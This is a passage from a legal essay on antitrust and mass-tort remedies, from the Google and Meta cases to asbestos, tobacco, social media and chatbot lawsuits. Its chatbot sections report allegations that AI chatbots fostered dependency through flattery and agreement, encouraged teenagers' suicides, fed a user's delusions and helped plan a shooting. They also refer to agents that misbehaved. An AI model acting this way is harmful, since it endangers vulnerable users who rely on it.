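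The Justice Department and a large group of states asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome at once, and to order the sale of Android after five years if competition had not recovered. They also wanted a ban on nearly all payments for default placement. Google offered to give up the exclusive terms and little else. The government had also sought the sale of Google's investments in AI companies, including a stake in Anthropic, but it dropped that demand in March 2025, before Mehta heard evidence on remedies, citing possible unintended effects on AI.

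In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android or to ban the payments. He prohibited exclusive contracts and limited default deals to one year. Google must also share parts of its search index and some click data with qualified competitors, and supply them with search results and ads while they develop their own. The judgment lasts six years. Alphabet's shares rose about 9 percent the next day, so investors had probably expected something harsher.

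Google had argued that the government could get only a ban on the illegal contracts unless it proved that Google would have lost its monopoly without them. Mehta rejected this reading of the Microsoft decision. Jackson had expressly declined to find that Microsoft would have lost its position without its illegal conduct, yet the appeals court sent the breakup question back for a new decision, which would have been pointless if such proof were essential. Mehta instead required stronger evidence of causation for more drastic remedies. A ban on the illegal contracts needs only an inference of causation, data sharing needs somewhat more evidence, and a breakup needs the most.

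He thought the inference against Google was strong, because its contracts shut out existing search engines, whereas Microsoft had targeted technologies that might have become rivals. But he also found ample evidence that Google had kept its lead lawfully, through better results, steady innovation and brand recognition. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a sale.

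Selling Chrome would also have been a poor remedy for the violation. The illegal contracts concerned other companies' browsers and devices, and more than 80 percent of Chrome's monthly users live outside the United States, the only market in the case. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would shift about 7 percent of the market to rivals, which would have left Google with more than 80 percent. Mehta added that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and users might end up with a worse browser.

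Concern for users was one of his reasons, but the others would have been enough. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Hovenkamp and Melamed (2025) defend the refusal mostly on grounds that would apply to a company of any size. They argue that a new owner of Chrome would probably choose Google as the default anyway, so a rule against paid defaults would return more searches to rivals than a sale would. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, calls the refusal Mehta's biggest mistake in *Google Search Remedies* and describes it as a departure from remedies that go back to Standard Oil. But Standard Oil was a combination of formerly separate companies, whereas Google built Chrome itself.

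### The payments to Apple and other partners

Avoidance is easier to see in the ruling on payments. Mehta accepted the reasons for a ban. Google's payments gave its partners a powerful incentive never to switch, and a ban might have opened a market that the contracts had frozen for more than a decade. It might also have led Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion from Google in 2022, to build its own search engine. Chipty estimated that a ban could move 31 percent of the market to rivals, more than four times the effect of selling Chrome, though Mehta found the estimate too speculative.

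Mehta refused the ban mainly because of the harm it could do to the companies that receive the money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared a loss of users that could put Firefox out of business. Executives at Samsung and Motorola testified that they would have less to invest in the American market, and an Apple executive expected fewer new products. Consumers might then have paid more for phones. Mehta wrote that he could not predict any of these effects with certainty, but that the risk was large enough to reject the ban, even if it could help restore competition.

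Apart from the harm to partners, he also argued that a complete ban could strengthen Google's monopoly, at least for a while. Apple and the others would probably keep Google as the default at first because their customers prefer it. Google would then receive nearly the same searches without paying for them, and could spend the billions it saved on extending its lead.

This argument is much weaker against a partial ban. Hovenkamp and Melamed would have either let Google share revenue with partners as long as it did not pay for default status, or capped the share of the market that its paid defaults could cover. They point out that Mehta's order apparently lets Google pay to be the default for 95 percent of users of Apple's Safari browser. They note that Mehta had rejected the same warnings about phone prices and browser competition when he decided liability, partly because the evidence was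 thin. He declined to consider a partial ban because he had too little evidence about how one would work.

In the payments ruling, the judge counted doubt about the harm to Google's partners against the government. In December 2025, when he settled the exact wording of the judgment, he instead followed an old rule that courts resolve doubts about an antitrust remedy in the government's favor, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies explains.

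The partners depended on Google partly because of the violation, since Google had spent years sharing its monopoly profits with them. A monopolist that shares its profits widely gives many other companies a reason to oppose a strong remedy, and a judge considering the public interest counts their losses against that remedy. An AI developer that shared revenue with phone makers or cloud providers could gain the same protection.

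### Generative AI in the search case

Mehta wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the liability trial in late 2023 had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did.

AI made the order stricter in some ways. Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, to keep Google from dominating chatbots by its old methods, and he named OpenAI among the companies that should easily qualify for Google's data. But AI also made him more willing to let Google keep paying for default placement, and he saw strong reasons "not to jolt the system". Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might take users from Google, and he hoped that those companies could outbid it if they built better products.

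That hope conflicts with some of his own findings. Google was still dominant, no new competitor had entered search, and Microsoft had added AI to Bing without winning any new default deals. Hovenkamp and Melamed accept that AI could in principle justify allowing the payments, but argue that Mehta needed significant new evidence to set aside his earlier findings of harm, and that he cited no economic evidence that the deals had become harmless. Rapid change can also be a reason for a stronger remedy. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, the court acknowledged that conduct rules may come too late in a fast-moving market, after the company has moved on from the conduct they prohibit.

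Mehta urged judges to approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility", since he had no expertise in search engines or AI and had to predict the future. He took the idea from *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which the Supreme Court told judges to be cautious with antitrust remedies. Yet the Court upheld an injunction against the main governing body of American college sports in that case, so a cautious judge can still restrict a powerful defendant. Mehta said he would reconsider a payment ban if his remedies did not substantially restore competition, much as the Supreme Court had asked the judge in the United Shoe case to do.

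Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the liability finding and reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want a ban on paid defaults. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the court to throw out the liability finding and argues that competition on the merits can never violate the antitrust laws. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out the remedies he ordered.

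### Google's advertising technology

Google also runs much of the system that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Publishers offer their space through a Google product called DFP, and a Google exchange called AdX auctions it to advertisers. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, found that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this market and had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together. The business brought in $30 billion in 2025, about 8 percent of Alphabet's revenue, according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

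The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, open the code that decides DFP's auctions, and eventually divest DFP. The department argued in its brief that only structural remedies could restore competition because Google kept changing the form of its illegal conduct. Judge Brinkema rejected all of these demands on September 2, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). In her full opinion, which became public two weeks later, she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed".

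She ordered conduct rules instead. Google must let rival exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX and must share more auction data with publishers. It must also stop steering bids from its main ad-buying tool toward its own exchange, unless that serves goals the advertiser has set. A monitor will oversee compliance. The rules last six years, although the plaintiffs had asked for 15.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) gives the fullest account of Brinkema's reasons. Brinkema thought that conduct rules could achieve the same result as a breakup, that separating the products would be too complex, and that courts do not normally order divestiture for unlawful tying. She also faulted the plaintiffs for not securing a buyer, although potential buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. Montoya objects that the judge tried to avoid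 disrupting a market that had been stable only because a monopolist controlled it. Montoya also argues that Brinkema gave too little weight to evidence that Google invented new tactics whenever it dropped old ones and that it had violated remedies ordered by foreign authorities.

The ad tech decision has defenders. Google told the court in its brief that the plaintiffs' lead economist had agreed, when questioned by Brinkema, that a breakup would be unnecessary if the conduct rules were well made and enforced. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* reports that Brinkema had observed at the trial that Google could probably delay a sale throughout an appeal, while conduct rules could start at once. Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, expects the rules to bring competition sooner than a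 breakup would have. PubMatic, which competes with AdX, welcomed the rules.

Hovenkamp and Melamed's defense of the search ruling does not carry over easily to ad tech. They think a judge is most likely to need this kind of breakup when a company acts alone and in ways that are hard for a court to police, as AT&T did. The search case was about contracts, which a judge can read and prohibit. In ad tech, Google wrote dozens of its own policies, some built into fast automated auctions, and could rewrite them at will. By Hovenkamp and Melamed's reasoning, Google's ad business was a better candidate for a breakup than Chrome.

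Brinkema also gave AI as a reason for restraint. She acknowledged that AI had changed advertising technology less than search, but thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. According to Montoya, she also saw AI as a threat to the stability and growth of advertising on the open web. Mehta had hoped that AI companies would compete with Google, while Brinkema was more concerned that AI would shrink the market the remedy was meant to repair. In both cases, a forecast about AI that the judge could not test favored the company that had broken the law.

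### Meta and the count of three failures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020 and asked the court to make the company sell Instagram, bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, bought in 2014, which billions of people use. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly and had not done so, because Meta's apps now compete with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. The FTC appealed. In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others urged the appeals court not to revive the suit, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

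After Brinkema's opinion, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* put the government's record in trying to break up major technology companies at 0–3. The count is accurate, but it combines different results. Boasberg found no violation, so he never had to decide whether a breakup would be too disruptive. Mehta and Brinkema found serious violations and ordered Google to change its conduct, so only their rulings show how judges choose a remedy. The Department of Justice (2026) presented the ad tech result as a victory, announcing that it had again won "substantial relief" while leaving open the possibility of an appeal.

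The Meta case shows how much delay can help a defendant. TikTok's enormous growth while the case was pending weakened the claim that Meta had a monopoly. During a long suit against an AI developer, new competitors could emerge and the reliance that Wilf-Townsend describes could grow.

### Doctrine and disruption

A company's size does not reliably predict whether a court will break it up. Standard Oil and AT&T dominated industries the whole country needed, and both lost most of their business, while Google kept an ad business that earned only 8 percent of its parent's revenue. The results depend more on whether the government proved a violation and on how the company had grown.

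| Case | Defendant's weight | Violation | How it grew | Breakup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil (1911) | Two-thirds of US oil refining | Found | Combined separate firms | Yes |
| U.S. Steel (1920) | About half of US steel when sued | Not found | Combined separate firms | No |
| AT&T (1984) | World's largest company | Settled before a verdict | Bought local firms, then grew under regulation | Yes, by consent |
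| Microsoft (2001) | Over 90% of comparable PCs | Found | Mostly from within | Ordered, then vacated |
| Google search (2025) | 89% of US searches | Found | Mostly from within | No |
| Meta (2025) | Billions of users | Not found | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp | No |
| Google ad tech (2026) | $30 billion a year | Found | Partly through purchases, which the judge did not find unlawful | No |

No breakup of a company that had grown mostly from within survived an appeal in these cases. The Microsoft court explained that courts have traditionally ordered divestiture to undo unlawful mergers, and that a single integrated company has no obvious place to divide it.

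Cases against smaller companies would help test whether size also matters. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld an order that JELD-WEN, a door maker, sell a factory it had gained in a merger. JELD-WEN is much smaller than Google, but because it had acquired the factory, the case fits both the legal explanation and avoidance. The best comparison would be a small company that grew from within, violated section 2 and faced a request for a breakup, but the government rarely brings such cases.

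Political sympathy for business explains little in the recent rulings, since Democratic presidents appointed Mehta, Brinkema and Boasberg to the trial bench.

Legal doctrine explains the Chrome and Android decisions and Meta's victory well, but it explains the payments ruling less well. In that ruling, Mehta believed a remedy could help competition but rejected it largely because of the harm to others. That is avoidance, though he was open about it and it was probably lawful, because antitrust judges, like those applying the *eBay* test, may weigh hardship and the public interest. Brinkema's reliance on AI and appeal delays falls between doctrine and avoidance, since she also thought conduct rules would work.

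Most AI developers have grown mainly by expanding their own operations rather than by acquiring other companies, so they would be hard to break up even if judges did not fear disruption. Their investments in one another are more vulnerable to a court order. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic. If a court found that one of these investments unlawfully reduced competition, the closest precedent would be the du Pont case, in which the company had to give up its General Motors stock. An order to sell shares could hurt the investor and make it harder for the developer to raise money, but the developer's models would keep running.

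## Mass injury claims from asbestos to chatbots

The judges in the Google cases could foresee most of a breakup's effects because each controlled the whole remedy. In injury lawsuits, many people share that control. Thousands of plaintiffs sue the same companies in different courts, and each jury decides only what its own plaintiff should get. A $2 million award to one dying worker hardly affects a large company. But if 20,000 other workers have similar claims and recover a tenth as much on average, the company owes another $4 billion, and nobody has considered whether it can afford the total.

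Most of these suits rest on state tort law, which covers civil wrongs that cause injury. A plaintiff can claim that the company was careless, which is negligence, or bring a strict product liability claim, which makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product can be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. State courts, where judges are often elected, hear many of the cases. Jurors, unlike judges, need not consider the many similar claims that may follow.

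### Asbestos

Clarence Borel installed insulation in refineries and shipyards around the Texas–Louisiana border from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. He sued the manufacturers whose products he had handled but died before the trial, and the jury awarded $79,436. A federal appeals court upheld the award in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, test its products, and warn the workers who use them. Because nobody could tell which company's dust had made Borel ill, the court let the jury blame all of them and held each one liable for the whole injury.

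The sum was trivial for the industry, but other courts adopted the reasoning, and millions of Americans had worked with asbestos. In the late 1970s plaintiffs' lawyers obtained decades-old letters written by asbestos executives. In one, from 1935, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan told a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Letters like this undercut the defense that the companies hadn't known of the danger, and juries began to add punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff.

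Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, although it had a net worth of about $1.1 billion. It faced some 16,500 suits and expected tens of thousands more, at a cost of about $2 billion. The filing halted all lawsuits against the company while the court worked out a plan. The plan sent every present and future claim to a trust, which received cash and most of the company's stock. The trust began paying in 1988 and nearly ran out of money within two years. From 1995 it paid 10 percent of the assessed value of each claim, and later 5 percent. The company went on making insulation without asbestos, and Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001.

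After Johns-Manville went bankrupt, plaintiffs who could no longer collect from it sued solvent firms with looser ties to asbestos, since each defendant could owe for the whole injury. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, reported in *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) that about 730,000 people had filed claims through 2002 against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. Defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion, of which 42 percent went to injured people and the rest to both sides' lawyers and other costs. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt by mid-2004.

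No court chose this outcome, and the Supreme Court, the only court that could have limited it, declined to do so. In the 1990s, groups of asbestos defendants and plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated class settlements that would have fixed payments for nearly everyone with a claim, including people who were not yet ill. The Court rejected one such deal, covering 20 companies, in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Justice Ginsburg wrote that people already sick wanted generous payments at once, while people who had only been exposed needed money to last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain fairly for both.

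Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, the Court rejected a $1.5 billion settlement that would have let Fibreboard keep nearly all of its $235 million net worth. Justice Souter wrote that the "elephantine mass" of asbestos cases called for national legislation, but he would not bend class action rules because Congress had not acted. Fibreboard went into bankruptcy in 2000 along with its new parent, Owens Corning.

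*Amchem* and *Ortiz* are strong evidence against the idea that courts generally avoid disruptive rulings. The justices knew that asbestos litigation was bankrupting companies, yet they rejected class settlements that would have been less disruptive. They could do so partly because the wider economy was not at risk. Builders had other kinds of insulation, and bankrupt manufacturers kept their factories open. Shareholders and claimants bore most of the loss, and customers were barely affected.

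Bankruptcy is less useful to a very rich defendant. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, facing tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, moved them into a new subsidiary that promptly filed for bankruptcy. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the subsidiary could draw on its parent's money and so was not in financial distress. Two further attempts failed, the last in 2025. Courts would probably treat Google or Microsoft the same way. An AI start-up with large debts and little profit would find bankruptcy easier to use.

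### Tobacco before 1998

Smokers filed roughly 800 suits against tobacco companies between 1954 and the mid-1990s. They won only two at trial, and appeals courts threw out both verdicts. Jurors tended to think that smokers had known the risk and accepted it. The companies also contested everything. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds said in the 1980s that the company won by making the plaintiff's lawyer run out of money.

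Both advantages weakened in 1994. An employee of a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson leaked thousands of pages showing that the company's executives had privately accepted decades earlier that nicotine was addictive. Mississippi then sued the industry to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. The companies could not blame a state for choosing to smoke, and they could not easily outspend it.

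Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 accepted about $206 billion over 25 years, along with limits on cigarette advertising. It was the largest civil settlement in American history, but the companies could pass on much of the cost, and the two largest raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days. Because the annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, states that had sued to reduce smoking now had a financial interest in the companies' survival. Some sold bonds backed by the future payments.

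### The Engle verdict and limits on punitive damages

The 1998 settlement left smokers free to sue. In Florida, a class action on behalf of hundreds of thousands of sick smokers, *Engle v. Liggett Group*, had already reached trial. The jury awarded $12.7 million in compensation to three representative smokers and then, in July 2000, $145 billion in punitive damages. The punitive award was the largest verdict ever at the time and far more than the companies were worth.

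The Florida Supreme Court struck down the punitive award in 2006 for two reasons. First, the jury had set a punishment for harm to the whole class before anyone had decided whether the companies owed each member anything. Second, Florida law does not allow punitive damages that would destroy a company financially, and the court found that this award would result in an "unlawful crippling" of the industry.

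But the court, while breaking up the class, let each member sue separately within a year. It also preserved the jury's findings that smoking causes a list of diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the companies had sold defective cigarettes and hidden the dangers. Thousands of smokers filed suits, and each had to prove only the facts of his or her own case, such as addiction, illness and loss. In 2014 one Florida jury awarded a smoker's widow $23.6 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $16.9 million. In 2015 the companies settled more than 400 of the federal cases for $100 million, about $240,000 per case.

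*Engle* is the clearest example of avoidance in the tobacco cases, since the court refused an award partly because the companies could not survive it. But the court was also following an existing rule, and its decision replaced that award with many smaller ones, which the companies have paid out of current profits over almost two decades.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from their insurer. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable, and that a defendant's wealth could not justify an otherwise excessive award. If a jury gave a chatbot user's family $5 million in compensation, a punitive award above $45 million would therefore risk reversal, however rich the developer was.

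These limits protect companies less than they appear to. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't in the lawsuit, and sent a $79.5 million punitive award back to Oregon's courts. Oregon's highest court upheld the award again, though it was nearly 100 times the compensatory damages, and it stood. The limits also apply to one award at a time, so a judge who reduces one verdict has no power over the next jury's verdict in another state. For that reason, federal appeals courts in the asbestos cases generally declined to bar repeated punitive awards for the same conduct.

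### The Illinois bond and the racketeering case

A company that loses at trial usually has to post a bond to keep the winner from collecting during the appeal. In *Price v. Philip Morris* (2003), an Illinois judge ruling without a jury ordered the company to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and set the bond at $12 billion. Philip Morris warned that it might have to file for bankruptcy and miss a payment of more than $2 billion due to the states that April. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then asked the judge to lower the bond, and he cut it by nearly half.

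The Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2005 by four votes to two, holding that federal regulators had authorized the words "light" and "low tar". Any justices who feared for the company's payments to the states had a reason to rule this way, but the court's reasoning did not depend on those payments. The bond ruling is better evidence that such payments may influence courts. The law would have let the smokers collect unless the company posted a bond for the full judgment, and the judge relaxed that requirement after officials who depended on the company's money asked him to.

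The federal government also sued the tobacco companies under the civil part of the racketeering statute, seeking $280 billion of their past profits, a remedy called disgorgement. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the statute allows only orders to "prevent and restrain" future violations, which rules out taking back past profits. The next year, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She banned terms such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but the appeals court's ruling prevented her from making them pay for the fraud.

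The majority's narrow reading of the statute is enough to explain why the $280 billion was not awarded. But the dissenting judge read the same words more broadly, so the majority had a choice, and the written reasons don't show whether the size of the demand made the narrow reading more attractive.

### Social media

Lawyers for injured children adapted the tobacco strategy to Instagram, YouTube and similar services. They attacked the design of the products, such as endless scrolling and night-time notifications, because a federal statute broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judges grouped the suits for shared preparation, with federal suits under a judge in Oakland and state-court suits in California under a judge in Los Angeles. They picked a few, called bellwether cases, to try early, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth.

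The first jury to decide an injury claim over compulsive social media use found against Meta and Google on March 25, 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said that compulsive use since childhood had caused her anxiety and depression. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages and held Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages, the Daily Journal reported. California requires nine of twelve votes in a civil case, so one more dissenter would have blocked the award.

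The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but more than 3,000 other individuals and families and about 1,300 school districts have sued Meta, Google, Snap or TikTok, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). If 3,000 individuals and families each won as much as Kaley, the companies would owe $18 billion in total. Many will win less or lose, since jurors have to decide what harmed a particular child. Before the next round of California trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in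 the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

Companies can also settle a bellwether case before it reaches a verdict. The first school-district case in the federal group came from Breathitt County, Kentucky, which sought more than $60 million to run a 15-year mental health program. All four companies settled in May 2026 for undisclosed sums, according to Fortune (2026), and the settlements covered only that district. The next school trial, for Tucson, was set for January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

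State governments have cost Meta far more than individual plaintiffs have. On March 24 a New Mexico jury found that the company had harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury found thousands of violations of consumer law and imposed a $375 million penalty, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000.

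A judge in Santa Fe then compared Meta to a polluting factory, Insurance Journal reported. The judge could have followed *Boomer*, in which a New York court let a factory keep running once it had paid damages. Instead, the order required Meta both to pay $567 million to repair the harm to young people in the state and to change its product, including by adding time limits and sending fewer notifications. New Mexico has about two million residents, and if larger states had won in proportion, the total would have been well over $100 billion.

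Twenty-nine states had joined the federal case in Oakland, and four of them began a jury trial there in August. Fines charged per violation add up quickly on a platform with millions of young users. At $5,000 each, ten million violations come to $50 billion. Meta calculated that a loss could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, nearly its market value, but legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta settled in the trial's second week, after the head of Instagram and several other current and former employees testified but before Mark Zuckerberg did.

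The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Texas made its own deal. It also ended a separate jury trial in Tennessee, which expected more than $750 million, The Daily Memphian's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement requires it to:

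- pay $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms;
- limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and block access from midnight to 6 a.m.;
- sort users into under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year;
- give an independent auditor access to its staff and data.

The guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 2 percent that morning. The deal needed Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's approval, according to Fortune (2026).

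Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report several objections. The auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta, the states must apparently keep the audits confidential, and Meta can keep infinite scroll. The rival clause also makes the states something like Meta's allies, because they collect nearly $5 billion more only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept equivalent limits. This is a milder form of the tobacco states' dependence, because Meta's payments don't depend on how much time teenagers spend on its apps, and the company is too profitable to be in danger of missing them. Individuals and school districts are still pursuing their claims, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubts that the deal will stop them.

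The states took a guaranteed payment instead of pursuing the trial to a verdict. No judge had to decide whether a trillion-dollar fine was lawful, so the case gives no sign of how a court would have handled one. It does show that the prospect of a jury verdict can force a company to redesign a product used by millions of people, which is disruptive but not ruinous.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

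Character Technologies runs an app on which users talk with artificial characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters. She also sued Google, which had employed the company's founders, licensed its technology and, she claimed, helped build the app. Her lawyers said it was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a chatbot.

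The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 she declined, writing that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, to the extent that they concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Most of the claims survived, including those against Google.

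The decision let families pursue their claims in court, but it was only one trial judge's view on a preliminary motion. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court ruled on either question. Companies that expect many similar claims have good reason to settle a case like this one, since an appeal could turn an unfavorable opinion into a precedent.

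### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. Seven more suits followed that November. The plaintiffs' lawyers in those suits say several features fostered dependency, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, and a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

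In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve of the California suits. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The order paused every case until a trial judge was assigned, which helps explain their opposition.

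By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove negligence. The families reply that OpenAI chose emotional intimacy over safety and that this choice was a design defect.

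Coordination gives Judge Schulman power that a jury deciding about a single death lacks. His ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service will affect all 33 families at once, and he knows it. His position is closer to that of the judges in the Google cases than an ordinary trial judge's would be in an injury suit. Still, a ruling for the families would only let them go on to trial, and it would not take ChatGPT away from anyone. A judge concerned about disruption could allow the claims and leave the amount owed to juries and settlement talks.

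Google told a federal court in San Jose that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims (Law360, *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Florida, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She responded in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

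State governments sued sooner than they had over tobacco or social media. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight share lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

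These suits will be hard to combine. Federal courts can bring federal cases before one judge, and California can do the same with California cases, but no court can combine these nine suits from nine state systems. OpenAI can try to move them to federal court, but that is difficult when a state sues under its own consumer law. Most of the accusations concern what the company said about its products, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not end them. Each state can also seek a penalty for every violation, so OpenAI faces the same risk of very large total penalties that frightened Meta.

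### How far the pattern extends to AI developers

| Industry | Largest costs | What kept the costs down |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | About $70 billion through 2002 and at least 73 bankruptcies | Bankruptcy, which moved claims into trusts that paid a fraction |
| Tobacco | About $246 billion promised to the states over 25 years | Higher cigarette prices, the ban on crippling awards, a reduced bond, states that needed the payments |
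| Social media | Up to about $18 billion to the states, and $942 million in New Mexico | Settlement during trial, payment over ten years |
| Chatbots | Undisclosed settlements by December 2026 | Unsettled law, grouping of cases, settlement before appeal |

Internal documents mattered in the first three industries, and AI plaintiffs may find them more easily. The most important record in a chatbot case is often the conversation itself, which the family can read before it hires a lawyer. The state suits also draw on former employees and on OpenAI's admissions about agents that misbehaved. But documents can't prove that the chatbot caused a death. Mesothelioma rarely has any cause but asbestos, whereas suicide usually has several, so a jury may blame illness or family trouble. That should make awards less predictable than in the asbestos cases and may keep the number of strong claims much lower.

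Damages that would be trivial for Google could bankrupt a young developer. Lenders following the verdicts could also stop lending to it well before a court ordered it to pay. Plaintiffs would then sue the developer's solvent partners, as asbestos plaintiffs did. Garcia sued Google along with a much smaller company, and the Connecticut estate sued Microsoft along with OpenAI.

Injury suits threaten users less than a copyright order to destroy a model would. The most likely results are age checks, time limits, warnings and chatbots that end certain conversations, and Meta has already agreed to several of these for its apps. State attorneys general can demand such changes, and they also have the most to gain from a long stream of payments. If one of them accepts ten years of installments from an AI developer, the next plaintiff to win a very large verdict against it may find, as the Illinois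 smokers did, that state officials are asking the judge to be more lenient with the company.

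## Copyright claims over AI training

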